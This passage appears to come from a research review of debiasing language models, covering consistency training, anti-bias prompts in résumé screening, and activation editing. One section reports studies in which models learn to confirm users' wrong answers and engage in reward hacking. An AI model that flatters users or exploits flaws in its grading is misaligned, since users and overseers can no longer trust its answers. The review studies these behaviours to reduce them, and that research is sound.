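Users' suggestions are sometimes right, and a selective model would still benefit from those. To test whether trained models are selective, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, and added a cue for either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, Gemma followed 66% of the correct cues and 58% of the wrong ones. After ACT, it followed 9% and 4%. In Llama, RMCT lowered the two rates from 58% and 56% to 5% each. Across all methods and both models,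 the drop for correct cues was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues.

These cues came before the answer options, where training works best. When cues came after the options, correct cues mostly lost less influence than wrong ones, but training had much less effect on both kinds.

How ignoring users' suggested answers affects accuracy depends on how often the users are right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly would lose accuracy by ignoring users who are right 70% of the time, and gain accuracy by ignoring users who are right 30% of the time. The consistency objectives are the same in both cases. Ignoring correct cues is a success if the aim is only to remove the influence of text that carries no evidence. But "I believe the answer is B" may be good evidence when an expert writes it, and the training doesn't teach the model to distinguish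 informative cues from uninformative ones.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by changing its targets. In one version, they kept the model's own answer if it was correct, replaced it with the correct answer if the cue was right, and dropped all other examples. The model followed more correct cues than after ordinary BCT, but also more wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, with cues that are right half the time, may work better. However, it requires known answers, and a major attraction of consistency training is that it works without them.

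#### Cue position

The next table shows the relative reduction (in per cent) in following wrong cues, by where the cue appears. A negative number means training made the model more susceptible.

| Model and method | Before question | Before options | After options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95 | 89 | 40 | 18 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92 | 79 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91 | 78 | 6 | 3 |
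| Gemma, RMCT | 92 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama, BCT | 72 | 46 | −15 | −21 |
| Llama, ACT | 93 | 70 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92 | 67 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97 | 92 | 75 | 62 |

ACT reduces bias by over 90% when the cue comes before the question, but has almost no benefit when the same remark comes at the end of the prompt. A developer who tested only the first position would miss this. RMCT in Llama is the main exception. RMCT's reductions in Gemma also seem fairly stable across positions, but much of that again comes from the model's preference for D. Under a stricter count that corrects for this preference, the reductions are only 18% when the cue comes after the options and 10% when it comes at the end.

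Late cues are stronger to begin with, which might make their effect harder to remove, so Gupta and colleagues compared early and late cues that had originally been about equally effective. ACT in Llama still removed 82% of the effect of the early cues but only 17% of the effect of the late ones. Wording was a much smaller obstacle to transfer here than position. When cues came before the options, most methods reduced the effect of unfamiliar phrasings about as much as that of familiar ones.

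### The attention heads that still carry the cue

Consistency training might remove the process by which a cue changes the answer, or only stop the cue from triggering it in some prompts. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) could test which happens because they had already traced the process to a few attention heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. "Reader" heads attend to the letter of the cued option, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. In three models and across four types of cue, the eight most important heads accounted for 69% to 92% of the answers that cues had changed. The heads were already present after pretraining, before the models were trained to be assistants.

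Researchers identify such heads with activation patching. They take a question that the model answers correctly without a cue and wrongly with one. They run the model on the prompt without the cue and record the chosen heads' outputs at the last token before the answer. They then run the model on the prompt with the cue, replacing only those heads' outputs with the recorded values. If the correct answer returns, the cue was acting through those heads.

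Gupta and colleagues applied this test to the errors that cues still caused after consistency training. Patching these heads corrected most of those errors, as the percentages in the table show. If training had removed the circuit, the errors would have had to arise in some other way, and patching would have corrected few of them.

| | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
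| Gemma | 82 | 84 | 84 | 86 | 91 |
| Llama | 65 | 60 | 68 | 69 | 81 |

Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models make fewer errors, but those that remain mostly depend on the same heads as before, which is more consistent with training suppressing the bias than removing it.

To find where training has its effect, Gupta and colleagues copied the attention weights from one block of layers in a trained model into the original. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the block after it reproduced at most 8%. In Gemma, the reader heads' attention to the trained cue also fell by about a fifth on questions that these two methods had fixed, but barely changed on questions where the cue still worked. ACT and AttCT therefore seem to reduce what reaches the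 circuit. The copying test can't locate the effect of RMCT, which also changes other kinds of weights.

The patching test covers only the remaining errors, most of which came from new types of cue. For the trained cue in Llama after RMCT, there were only five errors to test. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit*, these heads contribute only modestly to sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to written advice.

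Because the circuit remains intact, later training might undo the fix. Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every model on harmless instruction data, and cue following rose in all of them. It rose from 24% to 43% in Llama after ACT, but also from 56% to 70% in the original Llama. After accounting for the increase in the original, no method clearly lost more of its benefit than chance would explain.

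### Why the results differ

The early papers suggest that consistency training transfers well, but the October 2026 comparison suggests that it often doesn't. Part of the conflict arises because the papers use "held-out" differently. The near-perfect scores for ACT and AttCT come from new questions with familiar cues. Gupta and colleagues also obtained those scores when they trained Llama with the data and settings of Gautam and colleagues. The only result that still conflicts with Gupta and colleagues' findings is the 37% average reduction that Chua and colleagues found on new biases.

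The best-supported explanation is that Chua and colleagues varied the position of the cue in the training data, whereas Gupta and colleagues kept it before the question. When Gupta and colleagues trained BCT with cues at four positions, the rate at which Gemma followed new types of cue fell from 55% to 29%, and Llama's rate fell from 42% to 35%. These are reductions of 47% and 18%, compared with 23% and zero when the cue stayed in one position. Varying the position therefore explains much of the difference. However, Gemma's accuracy on questions without a cue also fell, from 45% to 37%.

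Other training details can matter as much. The standard version of BCT here also trains the model to predict the prompt text. Gupta and colleagues tested a version in Gemma that trains only on the response, leaves out the general instruction data and uses a higher learning rate. It removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue had come first, and it lowered the rate for new cue types to 19%. It was no more selective than the other versions. Training with cues in a fixed position therefore doesn't always produce debiasing that depends on position, and a weak result for one version of BCT doesn't show that the method itself is weak.

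Including reasoning in the training examples made only a small difference. When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on direct answers alone and tested it on prompts that asked for reasoning, new biases fell by 30% on average, compared with 37% when half the training examples included reasoning. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they didn't test new biases with direct answers, so the effect of reasoning at test time remains unclear.

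Nobody has isolated the effect of model size. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are probably much larger than the models in the October comparison, and a larger model might learn a more general rule. In the RMCT study, however, BCT transferred to new cues in the 8-billion-parameter model but not in the 20-billion-parameter one. Those two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that size alone solves the problem.

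Question difficulty may also matter. Imran and colleagues found smaller reductions from BCT than Chua and colleagues had, and suspect this is because they trained on fairly easy questions and tested on very hard ones. A model that can't work out the answer has less basis for rejecting a suggested one.

None of these differences explains the loss of correct cues. The loss appeared with all four methods, in both models and at every learning rate that Gupta and colleagues checked. The earlier evaluations couldn't have detected it, because they used only cues that pointed to wrong answers.

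### When the model is already sycophantic

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to a model that already behaves badly on clean prompts. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The users in these examples were always right, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani then applied several kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT.

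Sycophancy increased by an average of 18.8 percentage points after ACT and 10.0 points after BCT. ACT reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, which is within the range of chance. Africa and Mani explain that the models' responses to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so training copied the behaviour to their responses to cued prompts. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, by about 50 points. They suggest that the results differed because sycophancy was the more stable behaviour. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

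This result is compatible with the successes of Irpan and colleagues, whose models were usually not sycophantic on clean prompts. The starting model also mattered within the study. Averaged over the methods tested, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before Africa and Mani fine-tuned them. The average change was −0.2 points in versions that had also been instruction-trained. The main risk is therefore to developers who apply consistency training early, before other training has reduced sycophancy. They can't detect this sycophancy by measuring the counterfactual gap, because the gap is zero when a model gives the same sycophantic response to both prompts.

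## Anti-bias instructions and activation editing

Some methods reduce bias without retraining the model. A developer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, or edit the model's activations while it runs. Instructions take almost no effort to add, and they work with commercial models whose internals customers can't access. Editing activations requires access to those internals, but its effect doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions.

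### Instructions in simple and realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions on 111 résumés of IT workers, using names and pronouns to present each applicant as a Black or White man or woman. One instruction was a short legal reminder, and another told the model to question whether an unmet requirement was necessary. The other two prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

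In the simple tests, the models had little information about the employer when deciding whether to interview each applicant. The realistic tests added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some, the models also had to reason briefly before deciding, or accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models recommended Black applicants than White ones, averaged over the four instructions.

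| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes/no answer | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Meta's description, yes/no answer | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Meta's description, reasoning first | 2.4 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| The same, with strict selection | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 |

The Claude figures are for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the others. Asking for reasoning narrowed the gaps, but they widened again once the model had to be selective. The open model Mistral Small 24B had the largest average gap, at 12 points, compared with 2 points in the simple test. With some individual instructions, the gap reached 15 points. The models also favoured women over men, though usually by less.

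Part of the increase may come from closer decisions. Gemma-2 27B accepted about 95% of applicants in the simple test, which leaves little room for a gap, and every model became stricter when the prompt described Meta. But stricter decisions can't explain the whole increase. With one instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet still accepted 82% of applicants to Meta and favoured Black applicants by 7.5 points. With two of the other instructions, it accepted a similar share in the simple test, about 80%, but the gap was at most 1.4 points.

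Meta's page also contained passages praising diversity. When Karvonen and Marks deleted them and repeated the test on the commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size.

Karvonen and Marks found no references to race or gender in the models' written reasoning, either by keyword search or with GPT-4o as a reviewer. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable skills from government work. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

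### Which group benefits

This preference also appears without anti-bias instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used none, yet nine of the 13 models it tested from 2024 or later significantly favoured applicants with Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-associated names by 2.1 points. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found an advantage for Black and female candidates, across 29 models and 177 occupations. It reports that alignment training shifts the models' internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds.

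Newer models may be less biased. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. However, its prompts contained a brief job listing and no description of the company, so they resemble the simple tests that missed bias in earlier models.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of the same résumés, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model's average estimate was higher for men in both roles, by 1% to 3%. Differences in wording between the versions explain part of the gap. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models still gave men higher estimates in the recruiter role, but only one of four did in the expert role. An employer who checks only interview rates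 could therefore conclude that a model favours women even though it suggests lower pay for them.

### Low scores from rejecting everyone

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions could fail even in simple prompts. Nguyen and Tan tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on university admissions and hiring. Each prompt gave a few qualifications and a first name associated with Asian, Black, Latino or White people.

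To measure bias, they gave the model each set of qualifications with all four kinds of name and calculated

$$B = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of profiles and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions on profile $i$, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If all four decisions agree, $\sigma_i$ is 0. If one differs, it is 0.43, and if they split evenly, it is 0.5. The score therefore runs from 0 to 50. The table shows what several instructions did to Gemma's admissions decisions.

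| Instruction | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% |
| It is very important that demographics not matter | 5.5 | 4% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% |

The last instruction achieves a perfect score because the model rejects everyone. A model that rejects nearly everyone can also score well while being extremely unfair. If it accepts 3.8% of applications (rounded to 4% in the table), the bias score is highest when each accepted profile succeeds with only one of its four names. Then $4 \times 3.8\%$, or about 15%, of profiles have a standard deviation of 0.43 across names, and the score is $100 \times 0.15 \times 0.43$, or about 6.5. Gemma's score of 5.5 is close to this maximum, so its few acceptances depended heavily on the name.

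Llama 3.2 failed in the opposite way. Three of the six instructions made it accept every university applicant, which also gives a bias score of zero. A bias score is therefore only informative when reported with the acceptance rate.

### More elaborate prompts

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared several other ways of debiasing through the prompt. In their main test, a model reads a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun, and chooses which one the pronoun refers to. They measured how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, then averaged the absolute differences over 40 occupations.

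Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 27.8 points. Asking the model to be fair reduced the gap to 25.8, while several methods that make it reconsider its answer raised the gap slightly, to between 28 and 30. The most effective method asked the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. It cut the gap to 5.7 points, but accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 95% to 90%.

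Sivakumar and colleagues also compared each model's biases across occupations with the biases in its next-word predictions before it received the task prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the placeholder method lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69, but in three other models the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. They conclude that no prompt reliably stops a model's original biases from carrying over.

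These correlations measure the pattern of bias, not its size. If every gap shrank by 90%, the correlation would still be 1. Telling Llama 3 8B that all flutists are men and all drummers are women lowered the correlation to −0.62 but left an average gap of 18 points, so the prompt partly reversed the stereotypes instead of removing them.

Assigning the model a personality is no more dependable. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tested personality prompts on three models. The prompts changed the tone of the models' writing but did not consistently narrow the differences between groups, and they either preserved or increased bias in question answering.

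### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks responded to the failure of instructions by editing activations. They first ran each model on synthetic decision scenarios and averaged its activations separately for the two groups, such as prompts about Black people and prompts about White people. Call the averages at one layer $r_+$ and $r_-$. The difference $r_+ - r_-$, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $u$. They then calculated the midpoint between the two averages along that direction,

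$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right).$$

While the model reads a new prompt, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

This moves the activation to the midpoint along $u$ and leaves its components orthogonal to $u$ unchanged. Karvonen and Marks make this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

For an example in two dimensions, let the group averages be $(5, 5)$ and $(1, 2)$. The difference is $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.8, 0.6)$. The averages lie at 7 and 2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 4.5. Suppose an application from Todd produces the activation $(6, 2)$, which lies at $6 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.6 = 6$. The edit moves it back by 1.5:

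$$(6, 2) - 1.5 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 1.1).$$

If the same application from Darnell produces the activation $(2, -1)$, that activation lies at 1, and the edit moves it forward by 3.5, also to $(4.8, 1.1)$. The rest of the model receives the same activation for both applicants.

Two simpler edits work less well here. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it would leave the difference between Todd and Darnell unchanged. Ablation removes the whole component along $u$, so both activations become $(1.2, -1.6)$. This also equalises them, but at 0 along $u$, well outside the range of 2 to 7 between the group averages. In early experiments, ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, though it worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral.

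Whether the edit transfers depends on how the model represents other signals. Suppose mentioning a historically Black college shifts the activation by $(-3, -1)$, which is $-3$ along $u$ and $1$ at right angles to it. The edit cancels the first part and leaves the second, which can still affect the decision. If the model represented the college entirely at right angles to $u$, the edit would not reduce the shift at all.

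#### Relation to linear erasure

Affine editing developed from methods that try to make an attribute unreadable. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats. LEACE, which equalises the group averages, needs only one calculation. Karvonen and Marks note that researchers designed these methods mostly for word embeddings and for models that summarise a text in a single vector. Applying them to a model that writes text token by token is harder, partly because few datasets label each token with the attribute.

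The edit in Karvonen and Marks doesn't quite achieve linear erasure, because it includes a step omitted from the example. Before scaling the difference to length 1, they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which reduced the damage to Gemma-3. If the standard deviations in the example were 1.6 and 0.9, the direction would become $(0.6, 0.8)$. Moving both group averages to the midpoint along this direction would leave them 1.4 apart, compared with 5 originally. A linear classifier could still tell the groups apart at that layer, but the model doesn't necessarily use the remaining difference.

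### Transfer to résumés and colleges

The synthetic scenarios came from Tamkin and colleagues, who had used a language model to write 116 templates about decisions such as hiring and lending, each about a paragraph long. The test prompts contained real résumés and company descriptions, so they differed from the scenarios in context, length and sometimes task. For the college test, Karvonen and Marks also changed the signal of race by anonymising the résumés and adding membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory.

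The table gives the gap in interview rates with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black applicants or historically Black colleges. The last column shows the change in accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Names | Names, edited | Colleges | Colleges, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
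| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

Editing removed roughly 80% to 98% of the gap for names and 61% to 87% for colleges. It also reduced race gaps of 2.5 to 6 points to below 1 point with General Motors' description and strict selection. These are some of the best transfer results in the field, because a direction derived from short invented scenarios reduced bias in long, realistic prompts and for a signal that did not name race.

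The colleges may differ in prestige as well as race. Karvonen and Marks argue that a race direction from unrelated data would not have reduced the gap so much if race had little to do with the gap. This supports race as the main cause, but prestige could still explain part of the remaining gap. Gemma-3 12B, for instance, slightly favoured Georgetown and Emory after editing.

Every average gap after editing was below 2.5 points, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. With single instructions, the largest remaining gaps were 5.4 points in favour of women and 4.5 points in favour of Georgetown and Emory, both in Gemma-3 12B. Each of these figures comes from about 220 pairs of applications, so one point represents only about two decisions.

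Editing also made Gemma-3 12B accept many more applicants. With the legal reminder, its acceptance rate rose from 43% to 72% for White applicants and from 56% to 73% for Black applicants. Closing the gap between the groups can't explain why both rates rose above 56%. The edit must have changed something else that affected the decision, perhaps because the direction encodes more than race, or because the midpoint from the synthetic scenarios doesn't suit real résumés. Averaged over the instructions, the acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points in Gemma-3 12B, fell by 6.8 points in Mistral, and changed by less than 4 points in the other two models.

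All the prompts in these tests still contained an anti-bias instruction, so the results don't show how well editing works without one.

### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan looked for race inside the model in another way, with a method called distributed alignment search. They take two applications, such as a strong one from Scott and a weak one from Deandre, and record what the model decides about the strong application when they change its name to Deandre. They then search for a subspace, a set of directions among the activations, that can produce the same decision without changing the name. If $P$ projects an activation onto this subspace, they replace Scott's activation $h_S$ with

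$$(I - P)\,h_S + P\,h_D,$$

where $h_D$ is Deandre's activation. This copies whatever the subspace contains from Deandre's application and keeps the rest of Scott's. Training adjusts the subspace until the edited model's decisions match the recorded ones as often as possible.

In Gemma, the match reached 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring, at the prompt's last token in a middle layer. The subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced every applicant's values in the subspace with the average over applicants of all four races. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size. The table shows the results of using the subspace from free-text admissions prompts on other prompts.

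| Test prompts | Bias score before | After averaging | After random deletion | Accepted before | Accepted after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, free text | 13.5 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 41% | 4% |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | 54% | 74% |

Nguyen and Tan count only hiring as successful transfer. Even in hiring, deleting a random subspace achieved about 70% of the improvement, so knowing where the model represents race accounted for only part of it. With the bulleted list, the score was again low because the model rejected nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace, so the improvement did not depend on finding the right subspace.

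The direction of Gemma's racial bias depended on whether the prompt stated the applicant's race or implied it through a name. In the free-text prompts, Gemma accepted applicants with White-associated names most often, at 62%. When the prompt stated that the applicant was White, Gemma accepted only 19%, compared with 57% to 71% for the other groups. A debiasing edit may therefore have to correct opposite biases for names and stated race.

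The failure on the bulleted list is hard to attribute to format alone, because the instructions and the university's stated acceptance rate also changed. In the free-text prompt, the model was told to be very selective and the rate was 1%, whereas in the list prompt it was asked for careful consideration and the rate was 20%. Transfer in the other direction worked fairly well. A subspace from the bulleted lists reduced the score on free text from 10.9 to 6.4, and the model's acceptance rate rose by only 2 points.

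The method worked less well in Llama 3.2. Averaging lowered its admissions score from 14.2 to 9.6 but raised its hiring score from 26.8 to 37.8. None of its subspaces transferred usefully to other prompts.

### Why the two results may differ

Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and chose synthetic scenarios partly to test whether their own method had the same problem. The two studies differ in many ways at once.

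| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion |
| How they find race | Difference between group averages | Search for a subspace that reproduces the effect of changing the name |
| Training prompts | 116 varied scenarios | One template per task |
| Size of the edit | One direction each for race and gender | 500 of 2,048 dimensions, or 1,000 of 3,072 |
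| Layers | All | One |
| Tokens | All | The last |
| Groups | Black and White, men and women | Asian, Black, Latino and White |
| Instruction in the prompt | Yes | No |

The two papers also measure bias differently, which explains part of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks compare average interview rates, so decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out. Nguyen and Tan's score counts every profile on which the decisions differ. When Nguyen and Tan used a hiring subspace on hiring prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates fell by 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5, but their score fell by only 38%. Measured by the gap in acceptance rates, the edit looks almost as successful as those in the larger models.

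The size and location of the edit are a likely cause of Gemma's rejection of nearly everyone in the bulleted-list test, which the choice of measure can't explain. The edit changes 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the total, in the last token's activation, which leads directly to the answer. Deleting a random quarter made Gemma reject every applicant in the original admissions test, so an edit this large can change decisions for reasons unrelated to race. Nguyen and Tan report that smaller subspaces reduced bias better but needed more training examples.

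The variety of training prompts is another plausible cause. A direction averaged over 116 scenarios is less likely to include features of one layout than a subspace trained on a single template. Larger models may also represent race more consistently across prompts. Editing every layer might remove signals that editing only one layer misses, since later layers can recompute race from the unedited tokens.

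Neither study tested these explanations separately. Editing a single direction in Gemma 2B and testing it on the bulleted lists would show whether the method or the model matters more. Training a 500-dimensional subspace on the varied scenarios would help separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the edit's size.

### Stereotypes and hints absent from training

Editing can also target stereotypes in open-ended text. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) first strengthens a stereotype to make it easier to find. It adds a token for an invented country to the model's vocabulary, then trains only that token on 500 paragraphs in which the country's people are, for example, always late.

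They then make one of two edits. The first finds the attention heads that favour the stereotyped answer when a question mentions the invented country, and sets those heads' outputs to zero. The second calculates the average difference in activations between paragraphs that contradict the stereotype and paragraphs that express it, and adds this difference to one layer.

The training covered five stereotypes, about lateness, mathematics, spicy food, driving and drinking. To test out-of-distribution prompts, Islam and colleagues turned 66 sentences covering 45 other national stereotypes into requests such as "Continue this sentence: Italians are always". A language model rated the stereotyping in each response from 0 to 3. The table shows averages over five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. FairSteer is an earlier steering method that edits the activations only when a classifier detects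 bias.

| Method | Trained stereotypes | Unseen stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Debiasing prompt | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Removing heads, with the prompt | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Steering, with the prompt | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| FairSteer | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Both edits reduced unseen stereotypes, but this was an easy test. The original models scored only 0.42 out of 3, and the debiasing prompt, which both edits also use, removed most of that by itself. FairSteer barely reduced the five trained stereotypes yet almost eliminated the unseen ones, which suggests that short sentence completions are easier to correct than the longer texts in the main test. The new prompts still named a nationality and dealt with general claims about its people, so the test doesn't establish whether the edits would help with decisions about individuals or with prompts that only imply a nationality.

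Removing attention heads is also only partly specific to the stereotype. In another test on the trained stereotypes, without the debiasing prompt, zeroing 12 heads that the method had selected lowered the average score from 1.18 to 0.87. Zeroing 12 random heads lowered it to 1.03, a drop nearly half as large. Removing the full set of selected heads also reduced MMLU accuracy by up to 5 points, whereas steering did not measurably reduce it.

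*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each kind of irrelevant hint and subtracted it from the activations of models from five families. This modestly reduced bias. A direction for one kind of hint also reduced the effect of some others, but the direction calculated for a particular hint always worked best against it. Accuracy on the same questions without hints stayed between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% after subtracting a random direction.

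## Untargeted groups and implicit associations

Developers can't write pairs for every group that a model may treat unfairly. Training against gender bias might also reduce bias about age or religion, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

### Training on one type of bias

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training on the same StereoSet examples. In one example, a physicist is getting ready for work. The stereotypical continuation describes an older white man, and the anti-stereotypical one describes a young woman. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the anti-stereotypical continuation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the approach behind *BiasDPO*, trains it to prefer that continuation over the stereotypical one.

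The examples cover race, gender, religion and profession. The test questions came from BBQ, which also covers age, disability, nationality, physical appearance, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status.

DPO generalised better than fine-tuning to types of bias absent from training. DPO on gender alone did about as well as DPO on all four types, with only 993 examples instead of 8,497, while fine-tuning generalised best with all four types. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model learns more from comparing good and bad answers than from copying good ones, and that the gender examples also touch on other biases, such as social class bias.

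However, the gain that gender-only training matched was small. The table shows the percentage of BBQ answers that were not stereotypical after training on all four types.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 46.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
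| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 |

On average, DPO raised the score by 3 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 3.

The score also counts anti-stereotypical answers as unbiased. In one question, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model is asked which of them is productive. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, but a model that always names the wheelchair user would score 100%, while one that guesses at random would score 50%. Both training methods favour anti-stereotypical continuations, so part of DPO's gain may come from reversing stereotypes instead of ignoring them.

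### Unlearning hate speech against women

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transfer Unlearning*, found that reducing gender bias in GPT-2 also reduced racial and religious bias. They took hateful sentences about women and had GPT-4 pick out the words that made them toxic or biased. They then trained the model to make those words less likely, by minimising

$$\log P(x_i \mid \text{context}),$$

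where $x_i$ is the chosen word. Ordinary training does the opposite. The table shows how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence before and after 50 training steps, where 50% is ideal.

| Type of bias | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | StereoSet before | StereoSet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.4 | 56.1 | 63.1 | 61.2 |
| Race | 57.8 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| Religion | 67.6 | 63.8 | 57.0 | 53.2 |

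Racial bias fell more than gender bias. On CrowS-Pairs, training removed 35% of the score's excess over 50 for race and 27% for gender. On StereoSet, it removed 26% for race and 15% for gender. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model represents words like "women" and "Black" in similar ways, because both often appear in text about discrimination, so changing one representation also changes the other.

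A simpler possibility is that the model learned to avoid insults, which it would do for every group. In one of the paper's examples, "Women have no backbones", the word to unlearn is the insult. The experiment also had no control that unlearned neutral text, and Görge and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unaltered text can lower bias scores by itself. The religion results are especially uncertain because those parts of the benchmarks are so small that the falls come from four sentences on CrowS-Pairs and three on StereoSet.

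Two papers from 2026 also report transfer to other types of bias. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased small models for gender and race, and their scores also shifted for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Across all categories of CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, close to the ideal of 50. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2 to 46.2, leaving it with a preference for anti-stereotypical sentences.

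In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) teach models general procedures based on psychological research into prejudice. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based alternative. The approach reduced bias of types left out of training by up to 14.8 percentage points. But training alone had only a modest effect on the main benchmarks. Most of the improvement there came from having the model use one of these procedures to revise its first answer, which requires no lasting change to the model.

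### When other biases get worse

The main evidence of harm to untargeted groups comes from Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*. They tested four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the methods remove a bias direction from the activations, either in one late layer or in the last five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt. The researchers used each method to target gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, and measured all four types of bias in each of the 160 experiments.

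Their main measure merges StereoSet's language score $L$ and stereotype score $S$, both percentages, into one combined score:

$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}.$$

A perfect model has $L = 100$ and $S = 50$, and scores 100. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, and the score for untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. When the methods targeted race, for example, the score fell by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

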